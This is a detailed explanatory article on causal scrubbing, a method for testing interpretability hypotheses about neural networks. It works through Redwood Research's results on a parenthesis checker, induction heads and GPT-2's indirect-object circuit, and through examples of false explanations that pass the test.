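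The drawback is the amount of computation, since every path needs part of a run of the network and the number of paths can grow exponentially. In a transformer with 12 layers, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer, information can pass through or around each of the 24 blocks. That gives 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, paths, before counting heads and token positions separately.

A tester doesn't have to follow all of them, because one ordinary run on r supplies all of a node's unimportant inputs. The amount of computation therefore depends on the size of the interpretation, not the size of the network, but it's still exponential in the worst case. To test its most detailed hypothesis about a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, Redwood Research mixed up to 51 inputs in a single run, including one for each of 42 token positions feeding a single head.

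According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), treeification makes causal scrubbing impractical even for somewhat complicated hypotheses. The paper's method, ACDC, considers only which connections in the network matter, not what they carry. It checks each connection in turn and removes it if doing so doesn't make the hypothesis much worse by the standard of causal scrubbing. Each check is quick, but realistic models have so many connections that the search is also slow. The paper recommends ACDC for a first, coarse search and causal scrubbing for detailed tests of what information each node represents.

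### Why the replacements are as random as possible

Redwood Research also proved a theorem about which mixtures of inputs the algorithm produces. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier write-up of the method by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the theorem. Once the interpretation and the network are both treeified, there are many possible distributions for filling the copies of the input at random. Some of these distributions give each node of the interpretation the same combinations of values, in the same proportions, as it would receive if a single random input from the dataset filled every copy. Causal scrubbing samples from whichever of these has the highest entropy, meaning the most random one.

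For example, suppose z₁ and z₂ are equal in every input in the dataset. The interpretation's D node then always receives two trues or two falses. It still does under scrubbing, because the replacements for A and B must both agree with the single input drawn for D. But the hypothesis doesn't connect the exact numbers, so A might run on a 5 while B runs on an 8. Scrubbing therefore preserves the correlation between the two checks but destroys the rest of the correlation between the two numbers.

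The proportions stay the same because each input the algorithm draws, considered by itself, has the same distribution as a random draw from the dataset. The algorithm draws the reference input at random, then picks at random among the inputs that share some value with it. Each value therefore comes up as often as it does in the dataset, and every input with that value is equally likely. The same reasoning applies to each later draw.

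The mixture's entropy, a measure of its randomness, equals the entropy of the interpretation's output plus the information lost at each of the interpretation's nodes. For example, the check z₁ > 3 reduces ten possible digits to a yes or no, so scrubbing can replace the digit with any other that gives the same answer. If every node passed on everything it received, no information would be lost, and every copy would have to contain the reference input. Such a hypothesis always passes because nothing can be replaced.

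### Testing claims about directions and quantities

Causal scrubbing allows a replacement only if the two inputs have exactly the same value in the interpretation. That works well for yes-or-no features, but less well for a quantity such as the proportion of a sequence's parentheses that are open, since few other inputs may have the same proportion. A very detailed feature may occur in only one input. Redwood Research gives the example of web text with a particular first name at three given positions and a particular surname at three others. There is probably only one such text, so the algorithm can only swap it with itself.

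Researchers can partly avoid this problem by splitting a part's output, as in the earlier example of an MLP layer, into the value f(x) that a formula predicts and the remaining error:

MLP(x) = f(x) + [MLP(x) − f(x)]

This is true for any f, however inaccurate. If the researcher claims that only the formula's value matters, scrubbing keeps that value and takes the error from another input.

Suppose a component's activation is a single number, and the claim is that it represents ten times the proportion of open parentheses. On the reference input the proportion is 0.6 and the activation is 6.2, so the formula gives 6 and the error is 0.2. On another input the proportion is 0.3 and the activation is 2.9, so the error is −0.1. The scrubbed activation is 6 − 0.1 = 5.9. If the claim is right, the network should do about as well with 5.9 as with 6.2.

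A useless formula, such as one that always predicts 5, would fail this test. Its errors on these two inputs would be 1.2 and −2.1, and the scrubbed activation would be 5 − 2.1 = 2.9. This is the other input's activation, so it would contain no information about the reference input.

Redwood Research used this method on its parenthesis checker. The researchers proposed a function that computes the important part of one head's output from the proportion of open parentheses, and treated the difference between the function's value and the head's actual output as unimportant.

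Causal scrubbing tests a claim about a direction in an activation in the same way. The researcher splits the activation vector into its component along that direction and a remainder, then claims that only the component matters. Scrubbing replaces the remainder with the remainder from another input's activation.

This kind of rewriting can also deal with neurons that represent two features at once. Suppose a network should output x₁² + x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are independent and average zero, but it has only one neuron to do this. It computes (x₁ + x₂)², which is the right answer plus an unwanted 2x₁x₂. A researcher can put the unwanted term in its own node and claim that it's just noise. Scrubbing then takes the term from another input, which changes the error on each example but leaves the average squared error exactly the same, so the hypothesis explains the network's average performance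 but not its individual errors.

Rewriting the graph makes the method much more expressive but creates two problems. An activation such as 5.9 might be one the component never produces, and resampling was meant partly to avoid such values. More fundamentally, a researcher could replace the whole network with a table of its output for every input in the dataset. The table is an acceptable form of G, but a hypothesis about it wouldn't explain any of the steps inside the network. Chan and colleagues describe these rewrites as one of the biggest theoretical problems with the approach. Causal scrubbing checks whether an interpretation fits the graph the researcher has drawn, so someone still has to judge whether the graph is a sensible picture of the network.

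Redwood Research has also tried a generalised version of the algorithm, in which the hypothesis assigns a probability to each swap instead of permitting or forbidding it. A tester could then swap inputs whose values are only approximately equal. This would remove what Redwood Research calls an inconsistency in its approach, which requires exact equality for each swap but can accept a hypothesis that preserves performance only approximately. The generalised version has unsolved problems, such as how to combine two hypotheses into one.

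### Loss recovered

To turn the scrubbed loss into a score, Redwood Research compares it with two other losses:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The original loss is the loss of the intact network. To get the shuffled loss, the tester randomly pairs the network's outputs with the correct labels of other inputs. A hypothesis that the outputs are unrelated to the inputs would produce this loss, so it scores 0 per cent. A hypothesis that leaves the loss unchanged scores 100 per cent.

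The score is negative if the scrubbed network does worse than shuffling, and above 100 per cent if it does better than the intact network, which can happen when scrubbing disrupts something that was hurting performance. Redwood Research describes the percentage as an aid for comparing losses and warns that it isn't very meaningful as a fraction, so a score of 80 per cent doesn't mean that the researcher has identified 80 per cent of the mechanism.

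The baseline is also easy to beat. Once the labels are shuffled, a confident network will be confidently wrong on many inputs, and the usual classification loss is very high for confident errors. Suppose a quarter of a dataset's inputs are positive, the shuffled loss is 4 and the original loss is about 0. A hypothesis with a scrubbed loss of 1.2 then recovers 70 per cent of the loss. But a model that ignored the inputs and always gave "positive" a probability of 25 per cent would have a loss of only 0.56, which recovers 86 per cent.

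Redwood Research chose shuffling because it wanted to explain why the network makes the guesses it does, including its confidence in them, and an uninformed but cautious guesser doesn't make the same guesses. That seems reasonable, but it means a score of 70 per cent doesn't show that the scrubbed network is any good at the task.

### How the procedure differs from interchange interventions

The adder from earlier shows the difference between the two methods. The hypothesis was that site L holds S = x + y and another site holds z. The interchange intervention on (1, 2, 3) set S to 9 and tested whether the output was 12.

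Causal scrubbing starts from the same input, where the total is 6, and might draw (4, 1, 1), which has the same total but S = 5 and z = 1. It then takes the activation at L from another input where x + y is 5, such as (2, 3, 9), and the activation at the other site from an input where z is 1, such as (8, 8, 1). If the hypothesis is right, the network adds 5 and 1 and still outputs 6. If L really holds y + z and the other site holds x, the network adds 12 and 8 and outputs 20. Both methods can expose the mistake, but scrubbing does so without computing what the algorithm would output if S were 9.

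| | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Where replacements come from | Any input | Inputs that agree on the variable, or any input for unimportant parts |
| Use of the algorithm | The tester makes the same swap in it to predict the output | The tester runs it on ordinary inputs to see which ones agree |
| Expected result | Usually a specific new output | Unchanged average performance |
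| Replacements in one run | One or a few | As many as the hypothesis permits |
| Score | Share of swaps with the predicted output | Loss recovered by the whole hypothesis |

Because scrubbing never makes a swap in the hypothesized algorithm, Geiger and colleagues class it as an ablation method and represent it with the same three-variable graph as other ablations. This classification correctly describes what the tester compares at the end, but it understates how much scrubbing differs from ordinary ablation, because scrubbing chooses replacements based on what each variable is supposed to mean. If the researcher changes the claim about A from z₁ > 3 to z₁ > 4, scrubbing makes different replacements and the score can change.

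They also observe that scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network. An interchange intervention changes only the swapped sites and the computation downstream of them, and everything else keeps its activation on the base input. When a swap at one site fails, the tester knows which claim is in doubt, but a low causal scrubbing score could come from any claim in the hypothesis, or from several together. To find the fault, Redwood Research starts with a broad hypothesis, makes it more specific one claim at a time, and watches how the score changes.

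Buck Shlegeris, who co-developed the method, later concluded that something simpler than a recursive algorithm probably wouldn't have worked. Shlegeris sees the method's core contribution as giving a single number for an entire explanation, and finds it hard to see how to get that number without making all the replacements at once.

### The hypothesis's most aggressive prediction

Shlegeris also came to regret describing causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, and suggested thinking of it as a way to work out what a hypothesis predicts. A researcher who proposes an interpretation is committed to predicting that none of the permitted replacements will affect average performance. Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements at once, which gives a particularly aggressive version of that prediction. The researcher can then compare the prediction with what the network does, and a mismatch counts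 against the hypothesis.

Making all the permitted replacements at once is only one of many experiments that the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is true, performance should also survive any smaller set of those replacements. Shlegeris pointed out that a tester could instead search for the permitted set that makes the hypothesis look worst, and thought this would be equivalent to letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis before scrubbing. The most random set isn't always the most damaging, because some replacements can improve performance and hide the harm done by others.

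Even so, researchers have found the standard version hard to satisfy. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) drew heavily on causal scrubbing to validate circuits in transformers trained to have few connections. But in early results, one of the method's two conditions alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation, and the researchers used mean ablation instead. They acknowledge that their circuits aren't fully faithful by causal scrubbing's standards, but argue that the flaws of mean ablation are more likely to make a circuit look worse than better.

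## How published explanations scored under causal scrubbing

Redwood Research applied causal scrubbing to explanations of a small parenthesis checker, a small language model that continues repeated phrases, and GPT-2's handling of indirect objects. None of the explanations scored 100 per cent, and scores usually fell as the explanations became more detailed. Researchers still disagree about whether these results reflect flaws in the explanations or in the test.

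### The parenthesis checker

The first network is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers tested an explanation they had already developed by studying the network with other methods. They used randomly generated strings, which the network classifies correctly 99.99 per cent of the time.

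A simple algorithm can solve this task. Read the string from right to left, adding 1 for every ")" and subtracting 1 for every "(". The string is balanced if it passes two checks:

- Equal count: the total is 0 at the end.
- Nesting depth: the total never drops below 0 along the way.

For example, "())(" has two parentheses of each kind, so it passes the first check. But the total is −1 after the first step, so it fails the second check.

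The researchers thought that the network did something close to this:

1. A head in the first layer (call it the tally head) works out, for every position, what proportion of the parentheses from there to the end are open. A proportion above a half means that the total is negative.
2. The MLP layers turn these proportions into passes and fails.
3. Two later heads, the count heads, carry the result of the equal-count check to the position where the network gives its answer.
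4. A head in the last layer, the depth head, collects the results of the depth check from all positions and signals "unbalanced" if any of them is a fail.

The first claim was broad and covered only the last two steps. Under this claim, the count heads and the depth head pass on the results of their checks, and nothing else that feeds the answer directly matters. This recovered 88 per cent of the loss. The scrubbed network's loss was much higher on balanced strings (1.31) than on unbalanced ones (0.25).

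The researchers also plotted the heads' contributions to the answer and found that the count heads respond to the first parenthesis too. A string that starts with ")" can't be balanced, even if it has equal numbers of open and close parentheses. When they added "starts with an open parenthesis" to the claim about the count heads, the score rose to 93 per cent and the loss on balanced strings halved.

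A researcher could not have told from the original 88 per cent that the claim needed this correction. Most strings that fail the combined check also fail the equal-count check, so swaps based on the wrong feature usually do little harm. Redwood Research lists this as a general limitation of the test, since mistaking one feature for another barely lowers the score when the two are highly correlated in the dataset.

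| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Count heads and depth head carry the two checks | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Count heads also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, and the count heads rely on the tally head | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Depth head's input split by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| Split by position, with a corrected proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
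| Full hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

*Scores for the parenthesis checker. The fourth row includes the claim that a formula predicts the important part of the tally head's output. The fifth and sixth rows leave out the claims about the tally head's role in the equal-count check, and the full hypothesis combines the fourth and sixth rows.*

### Why more specific claims scored lower

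The researchers then added the claim that the count heads get their information from the tally head's output at the first parenthesis. The score fell from 93 to 88 per cent. As a control, they replaced that output with the tally head's output on a random string, and the score was still 84 per cent. The right information from the tally head therefore added only 4 points. Much of the 88 per cent came from parts of the network that this claim didn't concern, such as the depth head, so it isn't a score for this claim alone.

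The depth head was harder to explain. To test whether it combines a separate pass or fail result from each position, the researchers drew its input at each position from a different string that had the same result there. The score fell to 77 per cent, and the loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61.

This test is very strict because a single false alarm can make the depth head signal "unbalanced". If the input drawn for each position has a 2 per cent chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 40 independent draws is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. A claim that is nearly right at every position can therefore fail on most balanced strings.

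But the false alarms also revealed a mistake. The researchers had assumed that the tally head attended only to parentheses from the current position to the end, when it also gives some weight to earlier ones. A string could therefore pass the depth check at one position while a failure elsewhere still affected its input there. The researchers adjusted the proportion to allow for this, and the score rose to 84 per cent.

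Combining the detailed claims about the count heads and the depth head lowered the score to 72 per cent. The losses were roughly additive, at 0.53 and 0.68 when the two sets of claims were tested separately and 1.22 when they were tested together. Redwood Research expected a decline like this because the extra replacements are often stacked several layers deep, so small inaccuracies at one layer feed into the next.

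In one exception, a more specific hypothesis scored higher. The researchers split the depth head's input at each position into several terms and drew them from different strings, which raised the score from 77 to 84 per cent. They didn't believe the improvement was real, because mixing terms from several strings seemed to dilute the false alarms. The same hypothesis also permits drawing all the terms from one string, which brings the score back to 77 per cent.

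### Worse than a constant guess

About 26 per cent of the strings were balanced. Predicting that probability for every string would give a loss of 0.573 and a score of about 87 per cent. The full hypothesis had a loss of 1.22, more than twice as high.

One of the researchers acknowledged in a comment that they should probably have reported this comparison, but argued that the result was still meaningful. Scrubbing tends to preserve the intact network's extreme confidence, so any mistakes are heavily penalized. The researcher expected the scrubbed network to do much better than a constant guess if its outputs were rescaled to an appropriate level of confidence.

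The accuracy figures partly support this. The scrubbed network classifies 82 per cent of strings correctly, compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced", so it retains a little information about the input. Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the experiments, didn't object to using such numbers but thought nobody else should be expected to care about them without very extensive justification.

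### Induction heads

Induction heads are attention heads that help a language model continue a phrase it has already seen. If a text mentions "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again, an induction head looks up what followed "Ms" the first time and makes "Okafor" more likely.

To see how this might work, we need a little more detail about attention. A head computes a vector called the query at the current position and another called the key at each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. What it copies is a third vector, the value. The textbook account of induction, treating each word as one token, makes a claim about each vector:

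- The query comes only from the current token, "Ms".
- The key comes only from a "previous-token head" in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came just before. At "Okafor", it records "Ms", which matches the query.
- The value comes only from the token at that position, "Okafor".

The researchers tested this on a language model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They studied two induction heads in the second layer, using web text that ended in tokens where induction tends to help predict the next token.

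The induction-head scores use a different scale from the parenthesis-checker scores, so 72 per cent on one isn't comparable with 72 per cent on the other. For the induction heads, 0 per cent is the loss when the two heads run on another text and the rest of the network runs normally. This raises the loss only from 0.160 to 0.213, so each score is a share of that 0.053 difference.

The tests were also simpler. Everything that was important under the hypothesis came from the original text, and the rest came from one other text. The tests mostly checked which information reaches the induction heads and by which route, not what that information represents.

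| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Include all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Match on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave some first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Say what three of those heads do | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5. Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

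*Loss recovered when the researchers scrubbed the inputs to the query, key or value alone, and all three at once.*

The textbook account did reasonably well on values and badly on queries. When the researchers tested all its claims at once, it recovered only 35 per cent.

The first refinement accounted for the other first-layer heads. Many of them attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a predictable way, and the second layer can learn to use the changed version. The new hypothesis included what every first-layer head reads from the relevant token, but took the attention weights from the other text. This brought the score to 62 per cent.

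The researchers next allowed queries and keys to depend on the last three tokens. If "thank Ms Okafor" appeared earlier and the text has just reached "thank Ms" again, the two-word match is stronger evidence for "Okafor" than a match on "Ms" alone. This change raised the score to 76 per cent.

The third refinement addressed some first-layer heads that draw on every earlier copy of the current token. The positions of those copies vary between texts, so attention weights taken from another text fall on the wrong positions. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head unscrubbed gave the highest score, 91 per cent. The score rose partly because the hypothesis no longer explained how those heads worked, which left less to test.

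The fourth hypothesis put some of that detail back. If a head draws only on copies of the same token, its output should be nearly the same as if it drew only on the current token. For three heads, the researchers kept this predicted output when forming the queries and scrubbed the difference between it and the actual output. This lowered the score for queries by only a point. They returned to the second refinement's treatment of the keys, and the overall score was 86 per cent, which Redwood Research gives as its main result.

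A final version added exceptions for the previous-token head, which behaves unusually after certain quotation marks, after "a" or "an", and at full stops and the word "to". It scored 89 per cent. The researchers said this rule was clearly somewhat wrong because it lumps different exceptions together.

In every row of the table, the combined score is within about 1.5 percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the textbook account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90, or 36 per cent, and the actual combined score is 35 per cent. Six experiments on one model can't establish a general rule, but if scores generally multiply this way, modest errors could build up quickly. An explanation made of ten independent claims that each scored 90 per cent would score 35 per cent overall.

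Some of the people who had written an influential paper on induction heads roughly predicted the textbook account's poor score when the researchers asked them to guess it. The experiments added a way to find out what the account was missing. Redwood Research believed that it would have been significantly harder to reach such a precise hypothesis with improvised checks.

### Indirect objects in GPT-2

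The third case is closer to the circuits researchers usually study. Given "When Priya and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a bag to", GPT-2 small predicts "Priya". In the circuit that researchers proposed in 2022, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name into the answer.

They measured the logit difference, or how much higher the network scores the correct name than the repeated one. When they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, 87 per cent of the logit difference remained. Alexandre Variengien, who helped discover the circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing while working at Redwood Research. He took replacement activations from sentences with the same template but different names.

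In the first run, Variengien scrubbed every attention head outside the circuit but left the MLP layers alone, because the original study hadn't tried to explain them. About 50 per cent of the logit difference remained. The second run kept only direct connections between heads inside the circuit, and allowed MLPs to contribute only at certain points where information enters the circuit. This left 22 per cent of the logit difference.

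Results varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. The intact network's standard deviation was about 30 per cent of its mean. If the results roughly followed a bell curve, the scrubbed network would prefer the wrong name about a fifth of the time in the first run and more than a third of the time in the second. Variengien didn't know the cause but suspected that different names trigger different structures inside GPT-2. But with 100 samples, the average in the first run is uncertain by only about 6 points, so the drop from 87 to 50 per cent can't be due to chance.

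Variengien gave two reasons for the gap:

- Resampling does more damage than mean ablation in this case. An average activation carries no particular name, whereas an activation from another sentence may carry the wrong one.
- Scrubbing tests paths, and the earlier test only selected components. Under mean ablation, a name mover head could still receive the correct output of an earlier head in the circuit, even if the explanation included no direct connection between them. Scrubbing cuts any connection that the explanation leaves out.

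The second reason is a criticism of the explanation as well as a difference in method, because an explanation is incomplete if it omits a connection that the network depends on. Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than it had seemed from the 87 per cent figure, but that the results weren't low enough to cast strong doubt on the paper's claims. The circuit might still be one of the best small sets of paths for describing this behaviour, even if many other paths contribute in ways that nobody can describe briefly.

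### Newer circuits and simpler tests

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) is the clearest recent comparison with the full standard. OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero, with about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, and then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall loss. For example, the circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

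Even these simple circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. If a neuron's value means "yes" or "no", for instance, all of its "yes" values should be interchangeable. The researchers tested this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. Some nodes carry more than a yes or no. One has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

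The researchers used mean ablation for irrelevant nodes because resampling was a much harder test to pass. In response to Redwood Research's objections, they argue that unnatural average values matter only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and that in this case the values should hurt performance far more often than they help. They also argue that unpredictable effects should lower a circuit's score on average. Because the network might rely on variation that averaging removes, they deleted the circuits and confirmed that performance collapsed.

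This is a reasonable defence of mean ablation as a practical choice, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If a circuit works when the nodes outside it are held at their averages but fails when they vary, it may be missing whatever keeps the intact network working despite that variation. Alternatively, the resampled values may form combinations that the network can't process correctly. Mean ablation can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers say that some version of causal scrubbing will ultimately be necessary for full confidence in their circuits.

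They also warn against taking replacements from a closely matched prompt. In one task, the network has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Each pair of prompts used the same variable name, so swapping activations within a pair left the name unchanged and did not test the part of the circuit that copies it. Circuits scored well on this kind of test but were unsatisfying as explanations.

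But mean ablation is sometimes the stricter test. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses replacements from a corrupted version of each prompt. With mean ablation instead, its circuits for a documentation-writing task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. Whether a circuit seems to work can therefore depend entirely on the replacement rule.

Full causal scrubs still seem to be rare. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores circuits by mean ablation, checking that the circuit works when everything else is ablated and that the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is ablated. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) considers resampling, mean ablation and "optimal" ablation, which replaces activations with learned constants. None of these methods tests what the activations inside a circuit mean.

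### What does a low score mean?

A few months after the first results, Buck Shlegeris wrote under the Redwood Research post that the biggest regret about the project was having thought the numbers were easy to interpret. Shlegeris recalled scores "like 20% and 50%" (somewhat different from the published ones) and couldn't say whether they meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with some minor factors missing. It would have been appealing to call an explanation that scored 95% "basically correct". The actual scores were too low for confidence that the explanations were fine, but Shlegeris was agnostic about how bad the explanations were.

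Shlegeris was much more negative in a later review under the same post, writing that causal scrubbing makes explanations look bad because they really are unimpressive. Shlegeris thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of anything beyond a toy model, and that nobody was likely to. In Shlegeris's view, the main contribution of causal scrubbing was its negative results, which were part of why Redwood Research stopped working on interpretability a few months later.

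The scores were only part of the reason for that decision. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that they had made less progress than they hoped and that published papers had led them to overestimate how much researchers understood. Greenblatt acknowledged that they may not have read those papers carefully enough. They also went through possible uses of interpretability and often found an easier way to do the same thing without detailed explanations.

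Greenblatt also suggests why better explanations may not exist. Biologists can describe a body in terms of cells and proteins because these are natural units that interact in limited ways. A neural network may have no such units above the level of its basic mathematical operations. If so, low scores would be accurate, and no explanation could be both short and faithful.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, welcomed causal scrubbing but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a circuit. Nanda, Greenblatt and Shlegeris argued about this in a 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* They disagreed partly about why performance falls. Nanda thought some of the loss might come from clumsy ablations, which can, for example, change the scale of later activations or disrupt two heads that normally cancel each other out. The sceptical reply was that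 the explanation might be wrong, so there was no reason to blame the ablation.

They also disagreed about how high a score needs to be. The sceptics wanted about 99 per cent for large models. They argued that even a weak language model captures most of what a strong one does when both are measured against a very crude baseline. By one rough estimate in the dialogue, an explanation of GPT-4 that recovered less than 98 per cent of its performance would be no better than GPT-3.5, so it could leave out everything that made GPT-4 more capable, including whatever made it dangerous.

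Nanda found this argument compelling but doubted that the threshold was right. In Nanda's view, the important differences between models might lie in a few places, and an explanation could cover those without accounting for every small heuristic elsewhere. Nanda's favourite example was a head in GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating a word inappropriately. Restricting the head to that role preserved 77 per cent of its effect on the loss across ordinary text, but restricting it to a more specific account preserved only 30 to 40 per cent. Sceptics still considered this far from a complete explanation.

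The induction results are fairly strong evidence that low scores can reflect real gaps in an explanation. The score rose from 35 to 76 per cent when the researchers added information that the textbook account had left out, even though their replacements were still drastic. The depth head result is more ambiguous, because the test magnified a small mistake about the tally head into a large loss. The results for GPT-2's indirect-object circuit probably reflect both problems, but the two runs don't show how much each contributed.

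Good explanations of small networks can score well. Lawrence Chan, one of the method's developers, replied to Shlegeris's review that the explanation of modular addition through Fourier transforms had held up "quite well" under a hand-built causal scrubbing test. Others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. However, these are toy problems with unusually clean solutions. Chan agreed that researchers had been slow to adopt the method partly because it kept showing that their explanations weren't very faithful.

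Barez and colleagues note that in larger networks, components outside a circuit may handle unusual cases or make the computation more robust. An explanation could therefore describe the main mechanism correctly and still get a mediocre score. An explanation that ignores rare cases might be fine for describing typical behaviour but useless for ruling out rare, dangerous behaviour.

This is why Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that fool the network. In OpenAI's sparse-transformer work, for example, researchers found that one network tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. This happened even in the intact network, and long lists also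 fooled ordinary transformers of similar ability. Such a result shows that the explanation can predict behavior the researchers didn't build into it, though it doesn't show that the circuit is complete.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a similar shift by Nanda's team, from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on safety problems in current models, using measurable tasks to check whether a method helps.

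## False explanations that pass

A false explanation can pass either test even if the tester chooses the algorithm and the alignment in advance and never adjusts them. To find out when this happens, researchers need networks whose algorithm they already know. In March 2023, one group built small artificial graphs, wrote true and false explanations of them, and tested each with causal scrubbing.

One of their graphs added four random digits from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. The researchers tested 24 explanations, one for each order of the digits. The true order had a squared error of about 0, and so did the order with a and b swapped, because a + b equals b + a. The other orders had higher errors, which rose as the explanation got more of the steps wrong. Shuffling the labels gave an error of 68.2.

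As with the three-number adder, a wrong order allows replacements that change the total. Because this graph always gave the right answer, those changes could only introduce errors. When a network makes mistakes, replacements can also correct some of them, which makes it much easier for a false explanation to pass causal scrubbing.

### Cancellation

The researchers' simplest example of a false explanation that passes uses XOR. The inputs are two bits, the right answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and the network outputs the first bit. The false explanation is that the network outputs the second bit. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and draws the first at random, so the output is random.

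| Input | Right answer | Network's output | Original error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing changes the error on every input, but the average error is 0.5 before and after because the increases and decreases balance out. This is called cancellation. The researchers counted it as 100 per cent of the loss recovered. Strictly speaking, the score is undefined, because this network does no better than it would with shuffled labels, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0.

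The next example doesn't have this problem. The input is three random digits followed by either −1 or +1, and the right answer is the sum of the four numbers. The network computes the sum but adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. The false explanation is that the network ignores the last number.

Scrubbing replaces the last number with a random one. In half the runs, the replacement equals the original, so the error is still 2. In a quarter, a −1 replaces a +1, which cancels the network's mistake and leaves no error. In the remaining quarter, a +1 replaces a −1, and the error is 4. The average error is still 2, compared with 6 for shuffled labels, so the false explanation recovers 100 per cent of the loss.

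Squared error would only just detect this mistake. Its average would rise from 4 to 6, compared with about 55.5 for shuffled labels, so the false explanation would still recover 96 per cent of the difference between 55.5 and 4.

### Remedies for cancellation

One remedy is to compare the errors in each run before averaging them. In the XOR example, the expected error on every input changes by 0.5. In the sum example, the error changes by 2 in half of the runs, for an average change of 1. In both examples, the nonzero change shows that the explanation is false.

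But the tester has to compare single runs, because averaging several runs on the same input can bring the problem back. If the last number could also be 0, replacements of −1 and +1 on an input ending in 0 would give errors of 1 and 3, which again average 2.

Another option is to ignore the labels and compare the scrubbed network's output with the intact network's. A reader of Redwood Research's appendix on causal scrubbing argued for this with an example. In the example, a network computes sin(x), and the tester measures its squared error on data where every label is 0. If scrubbing turned the output into cos(x), the average error would be the same, even though the function had changed.

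In reply, one of the method's developers pointed out that matching outputs can hide mistakes too. If three parts of a network contribute sin(x), sin(x) and −sin(x), an explanation that includes only one of the positive parts reproduces the output exactly but omits the two parts that cancel.

Redwood Research also prefers average loss because a tester who compares whole outputs has to explain the network's noise. Even a randomly initialised network, which does nothing interesting, would need a detailed explanation. Critics respond that what looks like noise on one dataset might be a mechanism that matters a lot on another. The objection seems right if the aim is to predict what the network will do on new data, but less important if it is only to explain the network's average performance on the data at hand.

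Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis. The tester then scrubs the combined hypothesis, which allows a replacement only if both the original and the addition allow it. If the score changes considerably, the original left out something important.

This works for XOR. The adversary can add that the first bit also matters when the second bit is 1. Scrubbing can then exchange 00 and 10, but not 01 and 11. The four errors become 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the average rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

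The adversary can't raise the average error for the sum by choosing how to group the inputs. The error in each run is 2 plus the replacement number minus the original number. Within any group, the replacements have the same average as the originals, so the differences average 0 and the average error stays at 2. An adversary who could choose every swap individually could raise it to 3 by replacing every −1 with +1 and leaving every +1 alone. But the error under the worst possible swaps is less informative about how wrong an explanation is.

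Adversaries are also useful against explanations that supply the network with answers it can't compute. Redwood Research describes a game in which a network is asked for one bit of a number's hash (a scrambled version of the number), which it can't compute. In easy rounds, a right guess scores 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess scores 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The network can also answer "I don't know" for 0 points, which it does in hard rounds. It guesses in easy rounds, and averages 0.25 points overall.

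The false explanation is that the network outputs the right answer in hard rounds. Suppose the right answer in a hard round is 1. Scrubbing selects other inputs on which the network should output 1 according to this explanation, and half of these are easy rounds in which it happened to output 1. The scrubbed network therefore gets half of the hard rounds right, and its average score rises to about 2.6 points.

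A score that much better than the intact network's would make most testers suspicious. But in a larger explanation, the improvement could hide the damage done by other false claims. If the adversary adds the claim that the network treats easy and hard rounds differently, scrubbing can no longer swap one for the other, and the average returns to 0.25.

Nobody has a complete version of this remedy. The adversary may want to redraw the network's graph in a way that doesn't fit the original hypothesis, and Redwood Research doesn't know how to combine the new graph with that hypothesis. Redwood also suspects that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

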